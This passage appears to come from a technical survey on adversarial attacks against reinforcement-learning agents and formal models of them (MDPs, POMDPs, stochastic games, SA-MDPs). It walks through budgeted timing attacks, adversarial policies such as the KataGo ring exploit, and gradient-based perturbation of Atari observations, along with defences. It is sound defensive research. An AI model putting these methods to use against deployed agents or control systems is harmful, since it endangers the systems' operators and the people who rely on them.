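McMahan and colleagues illustrate their method on a 10×10 grid with patches of lava. The victim starts in the top-left corner and has 20 steps. It earns 1 for reaching the bottom-right corner and 1 for each further step it stays there, and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible value is 3. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions, near the top-right and bottom-left corners, and the victim's original route passes through the top-right one.

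| Situation | Victim's value |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3 |
| Optimal perceived-state attack (false readings) | −100 |
| Optimal true-state attack (moving the victim) | 0 |
| Optimal action attack | −160 |
| Computed defence, under the strongest attack | 3 |

In all three attacks the victim never reaches the goal, so the negative values correspond to five and eight entries into lava. The attacker who can move the victim anywhere in the region does the least damage. McMahan and colleagues explain that a victim moved into lava walks straight out again. The penalty is for entering lava, and an attacker who puts the victim there directly doesn't trigger it. The order of the three attacks is therefore little evidence of which surface is most dangerous in general.

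The victim defends itself by passing between the two unmonitored regions without entering either. This doesn't lengthen its route, because the grid happens to have a safe path that is just as short and the victim knows where the attacker can act. The meta-MDP alone is not enough to compute this defence. The victim has to choose a policy while anticipating the attacker's reply, which makes the problem a game built from the same four moments.

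### Budgets and timing

The allowed sets in the meta-MDP limit what the attacker can do at each step. They can't represent a limit such as "at most three attacks per run", because the attacker keeps no memory between steps.

The historical case is Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The first attacks on game-playing agents altered every frame, which makes detection more likely and is often pointless: in the video game Pong, it hardly matters what the agent does while the ball is far from its paddle. Lin and colleagues therefore let $b_t$ be 1 if the attacker alters the frame at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and asked for the attack that minimises the agent's total reward subject to

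$$\sum_t b_t\le\Gamma .$$

A game of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible attack schedules. "Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" treats the exact problem as too hard and instead uses a rule of thumb, which is to attack when the gap between the agent's probabilities for its most and least preferred actions exceeds a threshold $\beta$. In five Atari games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame, while altering 25% of frames on average.

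The threshold influences how often the attacker strikes, but the rule doesn't keep count. An attacker with one attack left should be choosier than one with fifty, and Lin and colleagues have no way to express that. The remedy is the same as for the attacker who jams the motors once, which is to put the count in the state. Let $U(s,k)$ be the victim's value when the attacker has $k$ attacks left. For an attacker who overrides actions,

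$$U(s,k)=\min\Big\{\,Q_k(s,\pi(s)),\ \min_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s,a')\Big\},$$

where $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected reward from action $a$ plus the discounted value of the next state with $k$ attacks left. The first option is to wait and the second is to attack. With $k=0$ only the first is available.

On the robot's grid, an attacker with a single override should wait until the robot is in cell 2 and then change "right" to "down". Overriding the first command in cell 1 could only delay the robot. The starting cell's value is 0.752 with no attacks, 0.135 with one and 0.024 with two, where the second attack helps if the first "down" slips. The attacker doesn't need to plan a schedule in advance, because it decides at each step from the pair $(s,k)$. A budget of $K$ multiplies the number of states by only $K+1$. For Atari images the table would still be far too large, but the attacker could learn a policy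 on the enlarged state.

This technique predates attacks on deep learning. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, studied planning when the transition probabilities may deviate from their estimates at most $D$ times. They added the number of remaining deviations to the state and solved the problem by working backwards from the last step. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist, if nature must choose in advance which states will deviate. This makes planning harder even though it restricts nature, because the states can no longer be treated separately.

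Later work uses the same technique. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) gives each of several attackers a budget for the whole game and computes their best joint attack by dynamic programming. In *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023), a defender has the budget and wants to trap a fixed attacker. The defender solves an MDP whose state consists of the attacker's state and current action and the remaining budget.

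*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the number of attacks left on a team in a variable $k_t$, which drops by one whenever the attacker changes the team's joint action. The attack hits one agent and then, over the following steps, the teammates who come to its aid. The attacker uses a trained network to predict the next 20 steps and favours starting when the expected loss is largest. Unlike the threshold of Lin and colleagues, this method looks ahead, but it still only approximates the best policy on the enlarged state.

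A limit on timing works the same way. If the attacker has to wait five steps between attacks, the state must include the number of steps since the last one. The victim may be unable to see either counter, and a fixed attacker with a hidden budget is again part of a POMDP for the victim.

### An attacker who cannot see the state

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the true state. If it sees only partial or noisy signals of that state, its problem is a POMDP even though the victim's policy is fixed, and it has to act on its beliefs about the state.

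Suppose the attacker can override one command by radio but cannot see the grid. It knows that the robot starts in cell 1 and moves right with probability 0.8. Its best plan is to send "down" at the second step, when the robot is probably in cell 2. If the robot slipped on its first move, the override only sends it towards cell 4, from which it climbs back up. Under this plan the starting cell is worth 0.221, compared with 0.135 when the attacker can see the grid.

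Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) pose a real attack this way in *Baiting AI*. They trained attackers to wear out the equipment of an industrial control system with small, well-timed disturbances while avoiding AI-based intrusion detectors. In the black-box and grey-box versions, the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the system and receives observations instead of the full state, so the paper models its problem as a POMDP. On a test rig with industrial controllers, the black-box attackers reduced the detection rate by 17% to 28%, and attackers with full knowledge reduced it by up to 99.95%. The stronger attackers also knew more about the detectors, so hidden state does not account for the whole gap.

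When there are several attackers and each sees only its own surroundings, the problem becomes a Dec-POMDP. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this formulation for attackers who harm the victims through neutral agents in a shared environment. All other agents keep fixed policies, and the attackers cannot access the victims' models or the global state.

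Calling an attack "black-box" doesn't determine which framework applies, because the term usually refers to the victim's network. The black-box attacker in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can't inspect the victim's policy and builds a substitute for it, but still perturbs the policy's state observations. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues let the attacker access only the victim team's observations and actions, yet they model choosing which agent to attack and what to make it do as an MDP over the global state. This model is consistent with the attacker's limited access only if the team's observations together reveal the state. Otherwise, the attacker's problem is a POMDP, and the polynomial-time result for the meta-MDP doesn't apply.

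### When the other side replies

Solving each of these MDPs gives a best response to one opponent with a fixed strategy. In the earlier example of the robot with crossed wires, an attacker could choose before each run whether to cross them.

| Robot's command in cell 2 | Wires straight | Wires crossed |
|---|---|---|
| "right" | 0.752 | 0.188 |
| "down" | 0 | 0.564 |

If the robot commands "right", the attacker's best reply is to cross the wires. The robot's best reply is then "down", so the attacker uncrosses the wires and the robot goes back to "right". Each reply is the correct solution of an MDP, but the replies cycle forever.

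McMahan and colleagues describe most proposed defences as moves in a cat-and-mouse game of this kind. They add that an attacker could lie about its method to bait the victim into a policy that suits the attacker. Zhang and colleagues use the alternation for training. They train an attacker against the current victim, then the victim against that attacker, and so on. The resulting victims performed well against strong attacks on simulated robots. On the small grid, though, a robot that always switches to its best reply would finish training with one of two policies, and the attacker's next move would cut the robot's value to 0.188 or 0.

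## Which attacks can a stochastic game represent?

The robot with the crossed wires can escape its cycle by choosing its commands at random. If it commands "right" half the time and "down" half the time, it earns 0.376 on average whether the wires are straight or crossed, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. Always giving the same command guarantees no more than 0.188. If the attacker also chooses at random, crossing the wires with probability 2/3 before each run, neither command earns the robot more than 0.376 on average.

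Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same payoff, called the value of the game, which is 0.376 here. A policy's exploitability is how far below that value an opponent's best response can push its payoff. It is 0.188 for the robot that always commands "right" and zero for the robot that tosses a coin, whereas in an MDP the robot would never need to randomize.

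### Shapley's game and Littman's equation

The wires and commands make up a matrix game, in which both sides choose once and receive a payoff. A stochastic game has a matrix game for each state, and the choices in one state affect which state comes next. Shapley proved in 1953 that the two-player zero-sum version has an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. Fink later extended this to any number of players with any rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1, according to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) similarly interprets the discount factor as the probability that the game continues after each move.

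Littman treats the case of two players with exactly opposed rewards, where a single function $R(s,a,b)$ can replace the two separate ones: the agent chooses $a$ to raise it and the opponent chooses $b$ to lower it. The value of a state then satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{b}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,b),$$

$$Q(s,a,b)=R(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

The Bellman equation for an MDP has a maximum over actions instead of the max-min. In a stochastic game, the maximum is over probability distributions $\pi$, because the agent may need to randomise. Each state is a matrix game whose entries include future rewards, and linear programming can solve it. One can start from guessed values, solve every state's matrix game, put the results back into the second equation and repeat until the values stop changing. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman notes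 that this procedure was proved to converge in 1953, before anyone had defined MDPs.

Littman's one-state example is rock, paper, scissors. A player who always chooses rock gets a reward of −1 every round against an opponent who always chooses paper, for a total of −10 with a discount factor of 0.9. Any other deterministic choice does just as badly against the option that beats it. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability has an expected total of 0 against any opponent.

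Littman also tried the equation on a two-player soccer game on a 4×5 grid. Any predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence, since the defender can stand where the attacker wants to go. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q, a learning version of the equation, and two with ordinary Q-learning. All four won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax policies won 35% and 37.5% of the games against their challengers, somewhat below the 50% that an optimal policy would achieve. The Q-learning policies won none. One of the Q-learning policies had earlier won 76% of its games against a hand-built opponent, more than either minimax policy, so its weakness did not show in games against ordinary opponents.

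### An opponent that falls over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) runs the same kind of test on simulated robots. The attacker controls another body in the same environment but can't tamper with the victim's sensors or motors, much as a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't add noise to its camera images.

They model the contest as a two-player stochastic game and then freeze the victim's policy $\pi$. In the notation used here, the attacker's transition function becomes

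$$T_{\text{att}}(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

This merges the victim with the environment, as for false readings, except that $b$ is now a legal move. The attacker doesn't know $T_{\text{att}}$, so it learns by playing. Gleave and colleagues argue that freezing the victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

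The contests were a penalty shootout, two versions of sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner has to get past a blocker to a finish line. The victims had learned by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, while the attackers trained for 20 million.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attacker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result.

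To find out why the victim lost, Gleave and colleagues masked its view of the opponent by replacing its readings of the opponent's position with a constant, typical starting position. They left everything else unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

A runner that can't see the blocker does worse against a normal blocker but almost always beats the adversarial one. The attack therefore works through what the victim sees, even though all of it is true. Its effect resembles that of a false reading, but a stochastic game can represent it because the attacker really is lying on the ground.

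The attack was weaker in sumo. In the humanoid version, a player who falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. It did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots, where the victim observes 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suspect that observing fewer such numbers makes the victim harder to attack, though the two kinds of body also differ in other ways.

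Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker trained against the retrained runner then won at least as often as the old one had, this time by tripping the runner.

The experiment differs slightly from the formal model. The soccer and sumo victims used networks with memory that the attacker couldn't see, so strictly the attacker faced a POMDP. This doesn't weaken the results, because a trained attacker's success is only a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is, and an attacker that could track the victim's memory could do no worse.

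### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially good at their sports, so stronger players may not have the same weaknesses. Go is a good place to check. Both players see the whole board, and one wins exactly when the other loses. Players also take turns, and Littman points out that in such games some deterministic policy is optimal. The state has to include past positions as well as the current one, because the rules forbid repeating a position. Nobody can compute the optimal policy, however, since Go has roughly $10^{172}$ positions.

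Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attackers could run the network on any position but could not see its weights.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a rule against premature passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically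 estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Amateurs beat this attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so a single skill ranking can't describe these results. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. These results are hard to reconcile with the survey by Standen and colleagues, which calls attacks by legal moves the least effective kind it covers.

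KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but not retrained ones. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed later versions of KataGo and tested two further defences. The first alternated attack and defence training for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives win rates for attackers trained or retrained against each defended program.

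| Victim | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, newer attacks added to training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
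| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use rings. A separate attacker found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. It induced that version to give away two stones for no reason and won 91% of games at 512 visits. After the paper came out, a reader of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the work, wondered whether one of the newer attacks also exploited a different weakness. KataGo's developer replied that it was still a ring attack.

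The defences had some effect. One new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program that had been through nine rounds, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The rounds of attack and defence repeat the cycle of the crossed wires on a much larger scale and do not reach an equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that approximate an equilibrium more directly, one of which has worked for the board game Stratego.

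These tests used no KataGo version newer than May 2024, so they are weak evidence about the Go programs of late 2026, which might now withstand the ring attack or might lose to a new variant of it. In either case, the stochastic game can easily represent the attack, but the equilibrium policy it defines is hard to find.

### Nature as the second player

An attacker who changes the environment's dynamics also fits into a stochastic game. Suppose someone can grease the floor of the robot's grid, so that a move from a greased cell succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. A robust MDP describes this by replacing the single distribution $T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ with a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions, known as an uncertainty set. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed the theory, in which the Bellman equation becomes

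$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Nature picks the probabilities, as in the uncertain POMDPs of Bovy and colleagues. We can write this as a stochastic game by adding an intermediate state $(s,a)$ after each of the robot's choices. Only nature moves there, and it receives the negative of the robot's reward. The discount needs the same adjustment as in the earlier half-step construction. If nature greases every cell, the value of the robot's starting cell falls from 0.752 to 0.667.

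The equation takes the worst case separately for every state and action, so it is exact only if nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for another. This condition is called $(s,a)$-rectangularity. If the attacker has enough grease for cell 1 or cell 2 but not both, and can't reach cell 3, the starting cell is worth 0.723. The equation gives 0.695, the value with both cells greased. A plan based on it is safe but too pessimistic, and on a larger grid it might send the robot on an unnecessary detour. If the attacker spreads the grease as the robot moves, the modeller can correct this by recording in the state which cells are already greased.

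Whether a disturbance stays constant or changes over time mattered for the drone with the dented blade, but rectangularity can remove that difference. Bovy and colleagues cite a result by Iyengar that constant and changing disturbances give the same value in an $(s,a)$-rectangular robust MDP, for a fixed number of steps or discounted rewards. In the discounted case, nature faces the same problem each time the robot takes the same action in the same state, so it has no reason to change its choice. This argument doesn't apply to the drone because the drone can't see its state.

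The attacker can itself be a learning agent. Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against a second learner that pushed them, and the survey by Standen and colleagues lists that work under stochastic games. Gleave and colleagues considered exact robust-MDP methods practical only in simple environments with few kinds of disturbance. Training an opponent works in larger environments but doesn't guarantee finding the worst case.

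### Overridden and noisy actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) defined two models for attacks on actions, the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP. Both are stochastic games whose transition functions include the override.

In the probabilistic version, the environment receives the victim's action $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and the attacker's action $b$ with probability $\alpha$:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a,b)=(1-\alpha)\,T(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\,T(s'\mid s,b).$$

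The rewards mix in the same way. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward when the environment actually carries out $a$, plus the discounted value of what follows. Littman's equation then splits in two:

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b).$$

Neither the attacker's nor the victim's best choice depends on the other's current action. Neither gains from being unpredictable, so both have optimal deterministic policies.

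The starting cell was worth 0.564 when the motors were rigged only in cell 2. If the attacker instead takes over one time in four in every cell and can choose any move, the starting cell is worth 0.434. In cell 2 the attacker still sends the robot down into the hole. In cell 3 it sends the robot back to cell 2, and in cell 1 it sends the robot down to cell 4, which is also next to the hole. The robot's best plan is still right, right, down, although on a larger grid it might be better to keep further away from holes.

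The noisy version is for continuous actions such as motor forces. The environment carries out $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$, a blend of the victim's action $a$ and the attacker's action $b$. For example, suppose both actions lie between −1 and 1, $\alpha=0.5$, and the victim's reward is the square of the blended action. The attacker can cancel any fixed $a$ by choosing $b=-a$, which leaves the victim with a reward of 0. If the victim instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, its expected reward is at least 0.25, because no single $b$ cancels both. An NR-MDP can therefore require a random policy.

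Tessler and colleagues also turned the two models into training methods and tested them on simulated robots. The resulting policies were more robust. They also often performed better even without interference, which suggests that part of the benefit came from more varied training rather than preparation for an attack.

The survey's claim that a stochastic game cannot represent action attacks is again defensible only on the strict reading, because no component of the game marks $b$ as an override of another agent's action.

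### Who moves first, and what the attacker wants

The value of a game can depend heavily on what each side knows when it chooses. With the crossed wires, there are three possibilities:

| When the attacker sets the wires | Value the robot can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Before the command, and the robot sees the setting | 0.564 |
| Before the command, and the robot doesn't see the setting | 0.376 |
| After the robot has given its command | 0.188 |

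Choosing actions at random helps the victim only in the middle row. In the last row, the attacker already knows which action the victim has chosen. McMahan and colleagues study an action attacker in this position, so they model defence as a turn-based game. If both sides see the true state, the victim doesn't need to randomize, and the game is much easier to solve.

The robust Bellman equation also assumes the last row, because it takes the minimum after the action is chosen. Applied to the wires, it would let nature pick the worst setting separately for "right" and for "down", and would give a value of 0.188. Real wires have one setting at a time, which affects both commands. A weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, lets nature make one joint choice for all the actions in a state. Under that condition the robot can again gain by randomising, and its value is 0.376.

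An attacker can know the victim's policy without knowing its next action. If the robot announces that it will toss a fair coin, but the attacker has to set the wires before the toss, the robot still gets 0.376. A game in which one side commits to a policy and the other then replies is a Stackelberg game. When the rewards are exactly opposed, committing first neither helps nor hurts the victim, so McMahan and colleagues can compute the best defence as a Nash equilibrium.

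This no longer holds if the attacker wants something other than the victim's failure. Suppose a robot can take a fast route or a guarded one, and a thief can jam the robot or stay away. Jamming gives the thief a payoff of 1 on the fast route, but −1 on the guarded route, where the thief is caught. Each cell gives the robot's payoff and then the thief's.

| Robot | Thief jams | Thief stays away |
|---|---|---|
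| Fast route | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Guarded route | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

Whatever the thief does, the robot earns 1 more on the fast route than on the guarded one. In the only Nash equilibrium, the robot takes the fast route, the thief jams, and the robot earns 1. If the robot can instead credibly commit to the guarded route, the thief stays away and the robot earns 2. The robot does even better by committing to take the guarded route slightly more than half the time. Jamming then loses the thief money on average, so the thief still stays away and the robot earns almost 2.5 on average.

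At exactly half, the thief is indifferent, and the robot's payoff depends on how the thief breaks the tie. McMahan and colleagues assume the attacker breaks ties against the victim, which makes the result a "weak" Stackelberg equilibrium. For a deployed system, the Stackelberg version is usually more realistic, because an attacker can study a frozen policy before acting, as the attackers of KataGo did. Games without opposed rewards may also have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, so they may not have a single value. Littman wrote in his retrospective that it isn't clear whether such games can be meaningfully solved.

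### Why false readings don't fit

Adding a false sensor reading to the state of a stochastic game does not deceive the robot, because every player sees the true state. Suppose the state (cell 2, reading 3) means that the robot is in cell 2 while its sensor reports cell 3, and the attacker chooses the reading. The robot would see both entries, so it would ignore the reading, go right in cell 2, and earn the full 0.752.

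The real robot sees only the reading, so the stochastic game would make the robot seem better able to defend itself than it is. Fixing the robot's policy avoids this problem, but if the robot can also choose its policy, the model has to hide the first entry from it. McMahan and colleagues hide it in their general defence game, which is therefore partially observable.

A stochastic game can represent sending a hostile message as a legal action, but the message can't deceive the receiver about the state, because the receiver already sees it.

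## Can a POMDP represent an attacker who falsifies observations?

Whether a POMDP can represent an attacker who falsifies observations depends on how the attacker chooses the false readings. It seems like the natural framework because, unlike a stochastic game, it hides the state from the victim.

### The first image attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that play Atari games from screen images. They trained agents on four games with three learning algorithms, then stopped the training and altered the images before the network received them. Each input was the last four frames, shrunk to 84×84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1.

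They borrowed a technique from image classification called the fast gradient sign method. For every pixel, it works out whether brightening or darkening would do more to turn the network against its preferred action, and then moves the pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$\hat x = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big).$$

$J$ is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the action it originally preferred.

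With $\epsilon=0.001$, the agent's score often fell by half or more. A change of this size is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so converting the image to 8 bits would erase it. The attacker would therefore need access to the network's input, and access to the screen alone would not be enough. Larger changes to fewer pixels don't have this limitation. In Pong, one such attack drew a fake ball below the real one.

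The attacker did not always need the victim's network. Huang and colleagues also computed the changes on a different agent trained for the same game, then showed the altered images to the victim. This did less damage but still lowered the score significantly in most games, even when the two agents had learned with different algorithms.

### Fixed probabilities and worst cases

These perturbations depend on the victim's network. Retraining the network changes the gradient, so the same frame receives a different perturbation. A POMDP cannot represent this dependence, because its observation function $Z$ is the same whichever policy the victim adopts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, therefore argue that a POMDP cannot describe an attacker who picks the observation that is worst for the victim's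 policy.

They proposed the SA-MDP instead, which in the notation used here is the tuple

$$(S,\;A,\;B,\;R,\;T,\;\gamma).$$

In state $s$, the attacker shows the victim a state $\nu(s)$ from the allowed set $B(s)$. The victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$, and the environment transitions from the true state $s$. The allowed set usually contains states close to $s$, such as all positions within the error of a GPS receiver. The analysis assumes that $\nu$ depends only on the current state and does not change over time. The image attack meets this assumption once the victim's network is frozen.

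For a fixed policy $\pi$, the value under the strongest attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_\pi(s')\big].$$

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the correct values. For a robot that acts on its sensor readings, the correct value for the starting cell is 0, as found earlier.

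This equation evaluates a policy but doesn't find a good one. In an MDP, one can find the best policy by maximizing over actions separately in each state. Here the victim chooses its action based on a reading, so it uses the same action in every state that the attacker can disguise as that reading. An action that is better for one of these states may be worse for another.

### Three states and two actions

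Zhang and colleagues show the consequences in an example with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99:

| True state | Action $A_1$ | Action $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | stay, reward 0 | go to $S_2$, reward 1 |
| $S_2$ | stay, reward 1 | go to $S_3$, reward 0 |
| $S_3$ | stay, reward 1 | go to $S_1$, reward 0 |

The attacker may report any of the three states at any time. (The printed list of transitions in the paper's appendix conflicts with its rewards and values. The version here agrees with them, and Kaplowitz and colleagues use it too.)

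Without an attacker, the best policy is $A_2$ in $S_1$ and $A_1$ in the other two states. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99)=100$. If an attacker reports $S_2$ when the state is $S_1$, and $S_1$ otherwise, a victim following this policy always takes the wrong action and earns nothing.

| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
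| Normal optimum, strongest attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss, strongest attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always $A_1$, strongest attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always $A_2$, strongest attack | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |

The coin toss is immune because it ignores the reading. The other six deterministic policies, including the normal optimum, each use both actions. The attacker can therefore always trigger the wrong action, so all six earn 0.

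Two theorems follow from this table. One is that deterministic policies may not be enough in an SA-MDP, whereas they are in an MDP. Every deterministic policy here does worse than the coin toss from at least one state, because "always $A_1$" fails from $S_1$ and "always $A_2$" does worse from every state.

The other theorem is that an SA-MDP may have no Markovian policy that is best from every state, even if policies can be random. To earn 100 from $S_2$, the victim must always choose $A_1$, whatever it sees, because the attacker can show it anything. But then it earns 0 from $S_1$, where the coin toss earns 50.

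The victim can still optimise its policy for a known starting state. If it knows that it starts in $S_1$, its best Markovian policy is to ignore the readings and choose $A_1$ about 90% of the time, which earns 60.7. With memory, it can choose $A_2$ once and $A_1$ ever after, and earn the full 100. But no single policy is best for all three starting states.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory could restore such a policy, and Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same example to prove that it can't. A policy that earns anything from $S_1$ under truthful reports must at some point take $A_2$ after a run of "$S_1$" reports. An attacker can produce the same run while the true state is $S_3$, where $A_2$ forfeits a reward.

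### How much can the attacker take away?

The coin toss loses nothing under attack because it behaves the same on every reading. More generally, Zhang and colleagues bound the victim's loss by how much its behaviour can change within the allowed sets:

$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

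$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. With two actions, it is simply the change in the probability of either one.

The bound is a very loose guarantee. In the three-state example, $\alpha$ is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if a false report changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

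In practice, it serves as a training target. Zhang and colleagues modified three standard learning algorithms to penalise the largest change in behaviour that any allowed reading could cause. For agents that pick the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty applies when a false reading could change the chosen action. They estimated the largest change either by a noisy gradient search or by computing an upper bound on the network's response.

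The table gives average scores without an attack and under the strongest of several attacks. The first three tasks use simulated robots, and the last three are Atari games with $\epsilon=1/255$, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent. The middle column shows scores for agents that trained on attacked readings half the time, without the penalty.

| Task | Undefended: clean / attacked | Trained on attacks: clean / attacked | With penalty: clean / attacked |
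|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

In Pong, the computed bounds prove that no allowed perturbation would have changed any of the agent's actions during the test games, so its score was guaranteed. In RoadRunner, a fourth Atari game, the bounds prove this for only 47.5% of actions.

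The middle column shows that training on attacks failed for the simulated robots, but this is weak evidence about training against a competent attacker, because the training attacks were poor. They searched for the reading with the lowest value by the agent's own estimate, and a reading that looks bad need not lead to a bad action. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) had already tried a simple form of retraining on attacks in Pong.

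The penalty makes the agent behave similarly on readings that an attacker could exchange, but it doesn't help the agent work out which state it is really in, because doing so requires memory.

### When the attacker is fixed

As with the swapped sensor reports, a POMDP is sufficient once the attacker's rule is fixed. Zhang and colleagues state this as a lemma in their 2021 paper. The false readings become the observations, and the attacker's rule becomes the observation function:

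$$Z(\hat s\mid s)=\nu(\hat s\mid s).$$

The states, actions, transitions and rewards stay the same. The optimal policy in this POMDP is the victim's best response to $\nu$, and in general it needs memory.

Suppose the attacker always reports "cell 3" when the robot is in cell 2 or cell 3. The robot can't tell the two cells apart from its current reading, so it can do no better than the plans worked out earlier, which earn 0.413 without memory and 0.666 with it. But this is an ordinary planning problem, and the robot doesn't need to consider what else the attacker might have done.

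Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the same effect on a larger grid with traps, where the attacker could report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. An agent with an exact solution to the original MDP repeatedly walked into a trap. It used a table rather than a neural network, so the failure came from the policy, not from how a network processed its input. They then held the attacker's strategy fixed and gave the problem to a POMDP solver, which produced a policy with only eight memory states and a nearly perfect score.

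An SA-MDP therefore contains a family of POMDPs, one for each rule the attacker may adopt. A victim that knows the rule can solve the corresponding POMDP, but one that doesn't has to do well in whichever POMDP is worst for its policy. Kaplowitz and colleagues use a half-step construction to turn this interaction between attacker and victim into a POSG.

### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

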